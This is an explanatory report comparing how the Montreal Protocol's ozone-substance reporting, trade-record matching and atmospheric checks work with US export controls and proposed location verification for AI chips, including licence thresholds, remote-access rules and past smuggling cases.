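# Production and Consumption Reporting for Ozone Substances Compared with Verifying Where AI Chips End Up

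## What each regime has to check

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty in which states agree to cap, and for most of the chemicals eventually end, their production and consumption of substances that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. US export controls on AI chips restrict who abroad may receive, and lately who may use, the processors on which companies train and run advanced AI models. States have checked compliance with the ozone treaty since the late 1980s. The chip rules date from 2022, and a bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on where exported chips are. How close such checks could bring the chip controls to the ozone treaty's standard depends on what there is to check in each case.

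### The ozone limits

In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states accepted a general duty to protect the ozone layer. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and 184 nations had ratified it by 2003, according to the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol*. Nearly every state has now joined. The treaty calls its members, which include the European Union, Parties.

The Montreal Protocol sets limits for each country's government. In the *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that collects the Parties' yearly data, the control articles begin with "Each Party shall ensure" and then limit that Party's production and consumption over a year. For CFCs, the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, each Party first had to keep its yearly figures at or near the 1986 level. The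 limit fell to 25 per cent of that level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, except for uses that the Parties agreed were essential. Producing countries could also make a further amount, up to 15 per cent of their 1986 production, for the basic domestic needs of developing countries, which had a later timetable. The treaty limits only the national total, so each government can choose how to meet it, for example by licensing importers, taxing the chemicals or closing a factory.

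The ceilings apply to chemicals in bulk. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1*, the current text of the treaty's definitions, defines a controlled substance as a listed chemical, alone or in a mixture. It excludes any chemical already inside a manufactured product, unless the product is only a container for transport or storage. Refrigerant therefore counts when it crosses a border in a steel cylinder, but not when it crosses in the pipes of a new air conditioner. The treaty defines "consumption" as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can consume a tonne of refrigerant that is sitting unused in a warehouse.

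The Parties can tighten the ceilings on listed chemicals through an "adjustment" to the treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt one by a two-thirds vote, and it binds every Party, including those that voted against it. The Parties have added chemicals to the list through amendments, which bind only the states that ratify them. By the end of July 1993, 65 Parties had ratified the London Amendment of 1990. The Ozone Secretariat's 1987 text of *Article 1* covered one annex of chemicals. The treaty now has five, the latest for hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

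### The chip limits

The chip controls rest on a US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, rather than a treaty, and on regulations that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and can rewrite. BIS first restricted AI chips on 7 October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised category 3A090 of the US control list, which defines them. Whether a chip falls into the category depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines its peak arithmetic speed with the length of the numbers it works on. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, which summarizes a later correction to the category, gives TPP thresholds of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600. The two lower thresholds matter for chips that also have high performance for their area.

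Owning an advanced AI chip is legal in most of the world, but exporting one to certain destinations or recipients requires a licence. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 exporters needed a licence for shipments to about 40 countries. They also needed one for shipments to any country if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. This headquarters test dates from 17 November 2023. A broader rule later absorbed it, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports BIS guidance that the test still applied after the agency stopped enforcing that rule. Two identical servers in Frankfurt can therefore have different legal standing if a German firm owns one and a subsidiary of a Shenzhen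 company owns the other.

A licence requirement is also less strict than a ceiling of zero. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain sales to China and Macau with case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the qualifying chips score below 21,000 TPP and include Nvidia's H200. That limit is more than four times the highest threshold at which a chip becomes controlled.

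The newest controls cover remote access to chips located outside restricted countries. Remote access generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives companies headquartered in restricted countries a "significant volume" of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, added up across linked sites. At 21,000 TPP each, that is about 570 chips.

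The same rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export did not permit. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients with US headquarters are exempt, subject to monthly reports. Specialists' accounts of the countries covered differ slightly, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also includes the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

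Because one agency makes these rules, it can change them quickly. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards, whereas an adjustment to the Protocol normally takes effect six months after the Parties are notified. However, no treaty backs the BIS rules, and nobody outside the United States has agreed to them. In *Part 732*, its guide to the regulations, BIS claims authority over US-origin goods wherever they are and over some foreign-made goods derived from US technology. Its authority over remote access is open to dispute. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, and that the agency had supported a bill to give it the power it now uses.

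### Reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement

A panel of government experts appointed by the United Nations (2007) defined verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. A later United Nations paper divides the process into phases: monitoring the parties' activities, technical analysis of the results, and a judgement about compliance. It treats that judgement as political as well as technical, even when the data are objective.

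A hypothetical example shows how reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement differ. Suppose a company in Malaysia tells BIS that it holds 500 licensed chips in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. This is reporting, whether or not the statement is true. A nearby server exchanges a signal with each chip every day, which is monitoring. An analyst then compares the company's list with the licence and the signals, notices that 40 chips have stopped responding, sends an inspector, and concludes that the company moved them without permission. She has verified a breach. If BIS fines the company, that is enforcement.

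In practice, one step often happens without the next. For example, a government may file reports on time that nobody tests, or an inspector may prove a breach that nobody punishes. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Bruna Avellar, an independent researcher, and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, stress that their methods detect violations and that an agency must still follow up to enforce the rules. BIS can by itself impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller that violates its regulations, but a criminal case needs an indictment from the Justice Department and then extradition. Under the Protocol, suspected breaches go to the Implementation Committee, a group of Parties that recommends a response to the other Parties.

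It is harder to say how sure a verifier must be. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that settles "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated the controls, yet they also defend methods that a determined smuggler could beat, because those methods make evasion more expensive. Both positions are reasonable, but they set different standards. The UN panel had already warned that, for goods with both civilian and military uses, attempts to break the rules may go undetected, or may be detected without anyone being able to confirm that they were illicit. AI chips are such goods, since a bank and a weapons laboratory can run the same H200.

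### Four questions

A verifier can ask how much of a controlled good was made, where it went, where it is now, and who uses it.

Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol requires each Party to report its national totals for production, imports and exports of every controlled substance within nine months of the end of each year. A Party does not have to report which warehouse holds a substance or who bought it, because the Protocol's limits do not depend on either fact.

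Parties do have to report some uses, where the treaty makes exceptions. They report separately the amounts they use as feedstock, meaning raw material that a factory turns entirely into another chemical, because those amounts do not count towards production. They also report how much methyl bromide, a fumigant, they use for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment of traded goods. Article 7 requires facility-by-facility figures only for emissions of one group of hydrofluorocarbons.

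In its guide, BIS tells a chip exporter to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The exporter answers these questions about a single transaction before the goods leave. The list does not cover the number of chips in the world, because the regulations set no limit on production.

Verifying where AI chips are still requires a count of them. Avellar and Grunewald observe that inspectors can confirm the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but these show past shipments rather than what a site has today, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs. Some licence terms depend on totals. The January 2026 policy that BIS published limits a product's shipments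 to China and Macau to half the amount that goes to customers in the United States, so checking compliance requires both totals. Every shipment must also meet a separate condition before export.

The other two questions stay open for as long as the chip works. Under the November rule, Morrison Foerster notes, a data centre may need a licence if it changes its use of the chips after export, even if the owner had no part in the original sale. A shipment can be lawful when it arrives and lead to a violation two years later, when the operator signs a large new customer whose parent company is in Beijing. A location check would not detect this, because the chips could still be exactly where the licence says they should be.

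Much of this difference between the regimes comes from the goods themselves. Cylinders of the same refrigerant are interchangeable, and once a technician has emptied one into a machine, nobody has reason to trace it again. A national total therefore leaves out little that a regulator would want to know. Technicians recover some gas from old equipment, but the Protocol does not count recycled amounts as production. It does call for separate figures on trade in two recycled groups, one of them the halons once common in fire extinguishers.

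A server of AI chips runs for years and can pass from a distributor to a reseller to a buyer the manufacturer has never heard of, so a correct total for a country's imports in March is a poor guide to what is in the country in December. Unlike a tonne of gas, a server carries serial numbers, so an inspector can look for a particular machine. This helps only while the number and the machine stay together. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro of a scheme that put dummy servers with serial-number stickers in front of inspectors, in place of machines already on their way to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to examine the labels for tampering and to test whether the equipment runs.

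## How production and consumption of ozone substances are reported

The Montreal Protocol's national totals begin as returns that each government compiles at home and sends to the Ozone Secretariat once a year.

### The yearly return

All 198 Parties must report, including the many that make none of the chemicals. A new Party first supplies figures for a base period. Under Article 7 of the treaty, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, this is 1986 for the CFCs and halons originally listed and a later period for chemicals added since. For HFCs in most developing countries, for example, it is 2020 to 2022. Most limits are percentages of these baselines, so a mistake in the base-period figures affects the limit in every later year. A government that has no actual data may submit "the best possible estimates" under Article 7.

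After that, each Party reports every year on its production, trade and feedstock use of each chemical, and on how much it destroyed using technologies the Parties have approved. Data for 2024 were due nine months after the year ended, by 30 September 2025. The Parties have encouraged earlier reporting, by 30 June.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12* sets out the current forms. An official answers six yes-or-no questions and then fills in only the forms that apply. Separate forms cover imports, exports, production, destruction, trade with states outside the treaty, and emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that factories generate as a by-product of making certain refrigerants. A country that only imports submits only the import form.

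The instructions leave the official little room for judgement. She enters plain metric tonnes and deducts nothing. If part of an import is exempt, she enters the full amount in one column and the exempt part in another, and the Secretariat subtracts it. She enters zero when the amount is zero, because an empty cell could also mean that the amount is unknown. Refrigerants often come as blends, such as R-410A, which is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125. She can report either the blend or its ingredients, but must not enter the same gas both ways.

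A separate rule covers goods that pass through a third country. If a ship carrying refrigerant from China to Kenya changes vessels in Oman, China reports an export to Kenya, Kenya reports an import, and Oman reports nothing. If a trader in Oman imports the refrigerant and then sells it to Kenya, each leg counts as a separate transaction, and Oman reports both an import and an export.

### From tonnes to a verdict

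The Secretariat then applies the definitions in Article 1 of the treaty. In their basic form they are:

Production = amount produced − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

Consumption = production + imports − exports

The limits apply to groups of similar chemicals, so the Secretariat multiplies each quantity by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential (ODP) before adding up the group. The ODP is how much ozone a tonne of the chemical destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, and the total is in ODP-tonnes. For HFCs, the Secretariat uses global-warming potential instead, which gives tonnes of CO2-equivalent. A country can therefore meet a tighter limit by switching to a chemical in the same group with a lower potential, even if it buys as many tonnes as before.

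Consider an invented developing country that makes one HCFC, gas A, and imports another, gas B. (HCFCs are the milder chemicals that replaced many CFCs.) Gas A has an ODP of 0.05 and gas B an ODP of 0.1. The country's baseline is 400 ODP-tonnes for production and the same for consumption. Developing countries had to bring HCFCs down to 32.5 per cent of the baseline in 2025, so both limits are 130 ODP-tonnes. Its return for 2025 contains these figures:

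| | Gas A (tonnes) | Gas B (tonnes) | Total (ODP-tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 6,000 | 0 | 300 |
| Destroyed | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Used at home as feedstock | 4,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Imported | 0 | 400 | 40 |
| Exported to another Party | 500 | 0 | 25 |

Production is 300 − 5 − 200, or 95 ODP-tonnes. Consumption is 95 + 40 − 25, or 110 ODP-tonnes. Both are under the limit of 130, so the country has complied. Without the feedstock deduction, production would be 295 and consumption 310, and the country would have exceeded both limits.

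Whether the country is found in compliance therefore depends on the 4,000 tonnes in the feedstock row. Suppose the factory sold 600 of those tonnes to refrigeration technicians. True consumption would be 140 ODP-tonnes, which is a breach, but the return would be the same and the Secretariat would still calculate 110. The production form gives one national feedstock figure per chemical and does not identify the factories.

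Since 1993, the Secretariat has not subtracted exports to states outside the treaty when calculating a country's consumption, though for HFCs this rule starts only in 2033. If the 500 tonnes of gas A had gone to such a state, consumption would be 135 ODP-tonnes and the country would be over its limit. It would probably also have violated the Protocol's Beijing Amendment, which forbids its members to trade HCFCs with non-members.

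Feedstock use is much larger than any use the limits still allow. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) reports that 20 Parties used about 2.2 million tonnes of controlled substances as feedstock in 2024. The treaty required every Party to end CFC production by 2010 except for exempted uses, but six Parties still reported making about 179,000 tonnes of CFCs in 2024, almost all of it as feedstock for their own chemical plants. All of this is lawful, and the feedstock deduction removes nearly all of it from the calculated totals. At their 2025 meeting, the Parties discussed feedstock in a separate group but could not reach agreement, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service for environmental talks.

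### What the consumption figure leaves out

Consumption in this sense is calculated from a year's production, imports and exports. It does not measure how much gas was used or how much escaped into the air.

Imported gas that is stored counts as consumption in the year of import, not the year it is used. A country's reported consumption can even be negative, if it destroys or exports more than it made and imported that year. The European Union's consumption of carbon tetrachloride, a solvent and chemical raw material, was minus 8,486 ODP-tonnes for 2025.

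Stocks also have an exemption. Factories sometimes generate a controlled substance by accident and store it until they can destroy it, which pushes production over a limit of zero. A government that reports this and confirms it has rules to keep the stored substance from other uses does not have to explain the excess to the Implementation Committee. For 2024, four Parties reported such excesses or stocks held for later feedstock use.

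Countries leave finished products out of their reports to avoid counting the same gas twice, so reported consumption differs from use. When a factory in Thailand fills an air conditioner and ships it to Ghana, the refrigerant counts toward Thailand's consumption, although it will leak in Ghana. At a workshop in Hanoi, a technical expert estimated that equipment in Vietnam held about 49,072 tonnes of HCFCs and HFCs in 2024, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). Vietnam's yearly return does not include that figure. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes how the Multilateral Fund, through which richer Parties pay for developing countries' compliance, is now helping 127 countries draw up inventories of used and unwanted gas. This work is separate from Article 7 reporting.

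### Who reports, and who corrects

Parties reliably file the reports Article 7 requires, though not always on time. By 28 August 2026, every Party had reported for every year from 1986 to 2023, and all 198 except Armenia had reported for 2024. The deadline for 2024 data was met by 170 Parties, compared with 190 for 2017.

The content of the returns is harder to judge. In its August report, the Ozone Secretariat listed eight Parties whose first figures for 2024 had put them over a limit and whose cases the Implementation Committee had not yet settled. Five of the eight cases ended when the Party corrected its own figure:

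| Party | Limit | First figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eritrea (HFCs) | 169,249 | 169,266 | 169,245 |
| Mozambique (HFCs) | 655,255 | 1,184,182 | 652,110 |
| Namibia (HFCs) | 774,924 | 916,622 | 600,368 |
| Uganda (HFCs) | 39,432 | 94,318 | 35,728 |
| Sri Lanka (methyl bromide) | 0 | 34 | 0 |

The HFC figures are in CO2-equivalent tonnes and Sri Lanka's are in ODP-tonnes. Of the other three countries, Cabo Verde and Guinea still had to provide an explanation. The Parties had postponed Saint Lucia's case under a decision on countries whose HFC baselines the pandemic had affected.

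Such changes can have innocent explanations. An official who enters both a blend and its ingredients counts the gas twice. Sri Lanka had imported its methyl bromide for quarantine treatment, which does not count toward a country's consumption. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025) records that Sri Lanka had corrected the same mistake for 2023. Eritrea's change was only 21 CO2-equivalent tonnes, equal to about 15 kilograms of the common refrigerant HFC-134a, or roughly one cylinder.

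A correction shows only that the government now reports a lower figure. Mozambique cut its figure by 45 per cent and ended up half a per cent under its limit, which could result from an honest recount or from an official working backwards from the limit. The Secretariat asks for an explanation when a figure is above a limit, so it tends to hear about mistakes that made consumption look too high. A Party that had reported half its true imports would appear to be in compliance and would not be asked to explain. To find that error, someone would have to compare the return with the exporters' figures or with measurements of the air.

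A Party can also clear an excess by revising its baseline, which changes its limit. Morocco did so for 2024. Mali has asked to raise its HFC figures for 2020 to 2022 from between about 51,000 and 107,000 CO2-equivalent tonnes a year to more than a million each year. Its reported consumption for 2025 was 1,571,571 tonnes, nearly four times its present limit. Either Mali overlooked most of its refrigerant market when it first reported, or its imports have grown enormously. The Committee was still considering the request in August.

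A correction can also work against the country that requests it. Belize asked to lower its 2021 figure from 1,137,903 to 112,035, which would reduce its limit. The size of the change suggests that somebody typed an extra digit.

### Licences

Import figures are more reliable if the government knows about a shipment before it arrives. Article 4B, which the Montreal Amendment of 1997 added to the Protocol, requires Parties to set up a licensing system for imports and exports of controlled substances. An importer applies for a licence, the government records the chemical and the quantity, and customs officers can check the cargo against the licence. If the government also sets quotas, it can keep the year's total under the limit instead of discovering an excess the following year. Licences must also cover used and recycled gas, even though the consumption formula excludes most trade in it, because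 smugglers could otherwise avoid the controls by labelling new gas as used.

A Party meets its licensing duty by setting up a licensing system, running it and notifying the Secretariat. Meeting the duty does not show how well officials run the system. The Implementation Committee's July 2026 agenda still included the licensing systems of Djibouti and San Marino. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non‑Compliance Procedure* (2026), one Party had failed for almost five years to notify the Secretariat that its system was in place.

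### The Implementation Committee

The Implementation Committee works from the Secretariat's data report. When a Party appears to have exceeded a limit, the Secretariat asks it to explain. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Committee asks for a plan of action with yearly targets and recommends a decision, which the Meeting of the Parties then adopts. After that, the Secretariat judges the Party mainly by the targets in the decision.

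If a Party misses its targets, the Parties can assist it, formally caution it or, as the last measure on their list, suspend some of its rights under the treaty. They first used this last measure in November 2025, when they suspended trade in HCFCs between North Korea and all other Parties.

North Korea's case had taken about five years. It exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2023. It kept to the plan in 2020 and 2022 and broke it in 2021, 2023 and 2024. The Committee asked for explanations in five separate recommendations, and the Parties issued repeated cautions. The amounts were small. For 2024, North Korea reported consumption of 51.43 ODP-tonnes against a treaty limit of 50.7, and production of 21.61 against 17.9. Its government called the suspension unacceptable and said its cuts had always depended on equipment and technology it never received.

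All the figures in this dispute came from North Korea's own reports. The suspension ends when North Korea reports data showing that it is back in compliance, or when the Parties decide otherwise. By July 2026 it had not reported for 2025. A false low figure might end the suspension as easily as a true one. With trade suspended, there should also be no exporters' records to check its imports against.

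Five of the Committee's seats were vacant until July 2026, when the Parties filled them by consensus at an extraordinary meeting.

### Why governments report

The Protocol relies on governments to report their own breaches, and it gets more honest reports than might be expected, partly because most governments have little to conceal. Fifteen Parties reported producing phased-out substances in 2024, and 52 reported exporting controlled substances. The other Parties are mostly buyers, and their suppliers report many of the same shipments.

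Money is another reason countries report. By October 2026, the Multilateral Fund had approved first-stage plans for reducing HFCs in 91 countries, at a cost of US$174.5 million, and the UN Environment Programme helps officials improve their data. Countries with approved projects also send the Fund's secretariat a second set of figures for the same gases each year, and staff there have found mistakes in it. Comparing the two sets is a weak check because the same government usually supplies both. The Fund's staff also find them hard to reconcile, since countries report blends differently in each.

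Trade restrictions give governments a reason to join the treaty. Each amendment obliges its members to stop trading certain chemicals with states that have not joined, and the rule on exports to non-parties puts the seller at a disadvantage. A country that stayed out would lose access to most of the world's suppliers. Since nearly every state has joined, the ban now applies to almost no one, and the Ozone Secretariat told the Committee that it had found no trade with non-parties for 2024 or 2025. The suspension of North Korea's HCFC trade puts that country, although a Party, in much the same position as a non-party.

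It is hard to say how much each of these reasons contributes, because all of them have applied to most developing countries for decades. The trade ban probably did more to persuade states to join, and the Fund probably does more to keep them reporting.

### The Kigali meeting of November 2026

The Fund's next budget was the most contested item when the Parties met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat's summary of the meeting, they agreed on US$695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The 2024 to 2026 budget was $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Before the talks, the Protocol's technology and economics panel estimated that the Fund needed between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, a range that allAfrica's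 *Rwanda* also reported. The Secretariat called the package adequate. If the panel's estimate is closer to the truth, the countries with the weakest reporting offices will probably feel the shortfall first.

The Parties' discussions of data dealt mainly with HFC-23, because the emissions that countries report do not match atmospheric measurements. Parties must report how much HFC-23 each factory emitted, but reporting how much it generated, captured and destroyed is voluntary, so readers often cannot check an emission figure by subtraction. In Kigali, the Parties encouraged one another to share emission estimates based on air measurements, also voluntarily, and asked their scientific panel for further analysis.

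The Parties approved steam plasma arc, a new way of destroying CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs. This affects the accounts because a Party can deduct destroyed gas from its production only if it used an approved technology.

The Parties could not agree on changes to licensing and data reporting. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that Cameroon, on behalf of the African Group, had proposed tools against illegal trade, more effective licensing, and training for customs and ozone officers. The negotiators could not agree even on additional optional tools, and they will return to the subject in 2027.

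## How the ozone reports are checked against trade records and the atmosphere

Analysts can check the figures that a government sends to the Ozone Secretariat against other governments' trade records and against measurements of the atmosphere. If India reports exporting 500 tonnes of a refrigerant to Kenya and Kenya reports importing 300 tonnes from India, at least one of them is wrong. Such paired records of the same trade are called mirror data. CFCs and similar gases stay in the atmosphere for decades and spread around the world, so chemists can estimate global emissions from air measurements without relying on reported figures.

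Mirror data compare the exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade, so they cannot reveal a shipment that both governments missed or misdescribed. Air measurements do not depend on declarations, but they give only an estimate of emissions, usually for the whole world or a large region. The Protocol limits production and consumption rather than emissions, and gas may leak many years after it is made, so scientists need a further calculation to link emissions to the limits.

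### Matching exports with imports

One country's import is another country's export, so the world's reported imports and exports of ozone-depleting substances (ODS) should add up to the same amount. In 1997 the Parties agreed that licensing systems should let exporting and importing countries compare their records. *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006) found that customs departments almost never compared them. The Parties had called for the study, which came from Chatham House, a London research institute, and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that does undercover work.

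The Secretariat made the first comparison in 2004, using world totals for 1997 to 2002. Countries had reported importing 2.22 million tonnes and exporting 2.10 million, a difference of about 5 per cent. Weighting the chemicals by ozone-depleting potential raised the difference to almost 13 per cent, and the Secretariat suspected that exporters and importers were sometimes naming different chemicals for the same cargo.

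In decision XVII/16, from 2005, the Parties asked exporters to also report the destination of every controlled substance, and the Secretariat tells each importing country how much other countries reported sending it. Decision XXIV/12, from 2012, lets importers name the country that supplied them but does not require it. The Secretariat gives the resulting totals only to the exporter concerned, and only if it asks.

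The Ozone Secretariat's August 2026 report gives the results for each year since 2012, including these:

| Year | Exports reported (tonnes) | Share with destination named | Imports reported (tonnes) | Share with source named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 385,371 | 72% | 468,993 | 31% |
| 2019 | 238,935 | 88% | 429,575 | 72% |
| 2020 | 562,754 | 96% | 477,686 | 59% |
| 2024 | 642,927 | 99% | 607,251 | 72% |

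Total reported imports and exports for 2024 differ by about 36,000 tonnes, or 5.5 per cent of reported exports. In 2019, reported imports exceeded reported exports by about 190,000 tonnes, or 80 per cent. In 2020, exports exceeded imports by 85,000 tonnes. The Secretariat gives the totals without explaining the differences, which vary too much from year to year to be used to estimate smuggling.

The named countries are more useful than the world totals. Exporters name a destination for nearly everything they ship, so the Secretariat can add up all reported exports to Kenya and compare the total with the imports Kenya reported. This would expose a country that had reported only half its true imports. If the two figures differ, it is harder to find which supplier's records do not match Kenya's, because 71 of the 167 Parties that reported imports for 2024 named no source for any of them.

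The comparison also comes late. In April 2026, at least fifteen months after every 2024 shipment, the Secretariat offered 71 Parties a summary of what importers had reported buying from them in 2024, and 25 said they wanted it. In May it sent 161 Parties the corresponding summary of what exporters had reported shipping to them.

Brack and colleagues describe several innocent causes of mismatches. Officials often confuse re-exports with goods in transit. Suppose a trader in Oman imports refrigerant from China and sells it on to Kenya, and Omani officials wrongly treat the cargo as passing through. China reports a sale to Oman, Kenya reports a purchase from Oman, and Oman reports nothing. The world totals still balance, but Oman's records match neither China's nor Kenya's.

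Customs codes cause other errors. In one large importer's records for 2004, shipments of refrigerant 22, an HCFC, appeared under the code for CFC-12. Mixtures are even harder to classify because their code can depend on how they are used. Sellers also sometimes record refrigerant supplied to ships as an export to gain a tax concession, even though it may never appear as an import in another country's records.

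A low consumption figure can also hide large imports and exports. Singapore reported CFC consumption of only 6.6 ODP-tonnes for 2004, but its customs data for that year showed imports of 2,008 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports of 2,043 tonnes, which nearly cancelled out in the consumption formula.

### The illegal CFC trade

CFC smuggling tested these records against people trying to hide their trade. Developed countries had to end most CFC production by 1996, but factories in developing countries could lawfully continue for years, and smugglers exploited the difference. Brack and colleagues cite an estimate that illegal trade in ozone-depleting substances reached up to 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, worth between $150 million and $300 million and equal to more than 12 per cent of world production. The treaty's drafters had not foreseen this trade, and it was well established in many countries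 by the time the Parties added a licensing requirement for imports and exports in 1997.

Smuggling into Europe and the United States declined towards the end of the decade, as enforcement improved, rules tightened and demand fell. It then grew in developing countries, whose CFC limits began in 1999. The study estimates that illegal trade in the mid-2000s was 10 to 20 per cent of legal trade, or roughly 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year.

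These estimates are rough because they rest on seizures, market surveys and conversations with dealers. EIA also wrote part of the study and supplied some of the evidence. The study estimates that seven Chinese companies illegally exported more than 8,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, based on what they told EIA's undercover investigators in 2005. It gives this as about 30 per cent of China's legal exports, but a footnote puts legal exports at 7,364 tonnes, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

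Nobody compared import and export records while smuggling into rich countries was at its peak. The Secretariat compared them in 2004, but the world totals did not help detect smuggling. If an exporter declares a cargo that is then smuggled past the importing country's customs, reported exports should exceed reported imports. For new CFCs between 1997 and 2002, reported imports instead exceeded reported exports by about 55,000 tonnes.

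Records for pairs of countries were more revealing. A UN Environment Programme study compared the customs statistics of Asian trading partners and found gaps such as these, in tonnes of CFCs:

| Year | Exporter and importer | Exporter's figure | Importer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | India to Thailand | 3,472 | 877 |
| 2001 | China to Thailand | 308 | 1,653 |
| 2003 | China to Malaysia | 1,288 | 414 |
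| 2004 | China to Indonesia | 1,529 | 248 |

The researchers chose these cases because the gaps were large, but no pair of countries matched in any year they examined.

In Indonesia the gap fits other evidence of smuggling. China had recorded exports to many Indonesian companies, although Indonesia had licensed only one importer. One Indonesian smuggler told EIA that his company alone brought in about 1,800 tonnes a year from China. That is more than China recorded exporting to the whole country in 2004, so either he was exaggerating or some cargoes went undeclared in both countries. China later promised to license sales only to Indonesia's registered importer. The comparison worked because China had recorded the destination even though the buyers had no right to import the goods.

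### Asking before the cargo leaves

The UN Environment Programme also runs a voluntary system, called informal prior informed consent (iPIC), that lets officials compare records before a shipment leaves. It moved from paper to a secure website in 2006. By October 2025, 112 countries and the European Union had joined, according to UNEP OzonAction, the programme's ozone branch.

Each member lists the companies that may import or export controlled substances. When a Chinese company applies to export HCFC-22 to Nigeria, for example, an official in Beijing can check whether the buyer is on Nigeria's list and ask a named Nigerian official whether the shipment is acceptable. If the buyer has no licence or has used up its quota, the Chinese official can refuse the export.

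Officials made about 5,800 such queries in 2023 and 2024, covering about 250,000 tonnes. Recorded rejections came to 1,895 tonnes, less than 1 per cent. The reasons included exceeded quotas, mismatched names and false licences. The UN office never learned the outcome for another 105,673 tonnes, or 42 per cent.

The low rejection rate could mean that little of the trade was illegal, or that smugglers avoid exporters who would make a query. A query begins only when somebody tells the exporting government about a shipment. Even so, a warning before departure is more useful than a discrepancy discovered more than a year later, and the exporting country loses little by refusing a shipment. Over ten years, iPIC's recorded rejections totaled more than 7,000 tonnes.

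Earlier practice was weaker. In the mid-2000s, European companies that exported CFCs to developing countries were supposed to get written confirmation that the importing country needed them. Brack and colleagues report that the companies asked twice and, if nobody answered, shipped the CFCs anyway.

### What matching cannot detect

A company that secretly makes a banned gas and sells it to a factory in the same country leaves no trade record, so no foreign government has a figure to compare.

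Smugglers can also give both customs services the same false description. In July 2003, Philippine officers opened two containers from Shanghai that the shipper had declared as HCFC-22. Behind two layers of HCFC-22 cylinders, they found 2,076 cylinders holding 28 tonnes of CFC-12. If nobody had looked, both countries could have recorded the shipment as HCFC-22, and their records would have matched. Inspectors can detect this kind of fraud by opening containers or testing the gas in cylinders.

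Smugglers have also passed off new gas as used. In a 2003 South African case, they brought in new CFCs from neighbouring countries, claimed to have recovered them from refrigeration equipment in gold mines, and exported them to the United States as used gas. The exporting and importing countries can report the same tonnage for such a cargo without either government knowing that the gas is new.

Matching trade reports also can't rule out false claims of feedstock use. Parties reported exporting about 25,000 tonnes of phased-out substances as feedstock in 2024, nearly all of it carbon tetrachloride. If the buyer's government reports the same tonnage, that confirms the delivery, but not that the buyer turned the chemical into something else, as the feedstock deduction requires. An inspector would need the plant's production records to check this, and the Protocol has no inspectors of its own.

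### Estimating emissions from the air

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, and an international network called AGAGE measure ozone-depleting gases at remote sites around the world. Far from factories the air is well mixed, so a few dozen stations can give a good estimate of how much CFC-11 the whole atmosphere contains. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere slowly destroys the gas. Scientists therefore calculate emissions like this:

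Emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the air

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the air contains 5 million tonnes of a gas and that a molecule lasts 50 years on average. The atmosphere then destroys about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released about 60,000 tonnes that year. If it falls by 27,000 tonnes in a later year, releases must have risen to about 73,000 tonnes.

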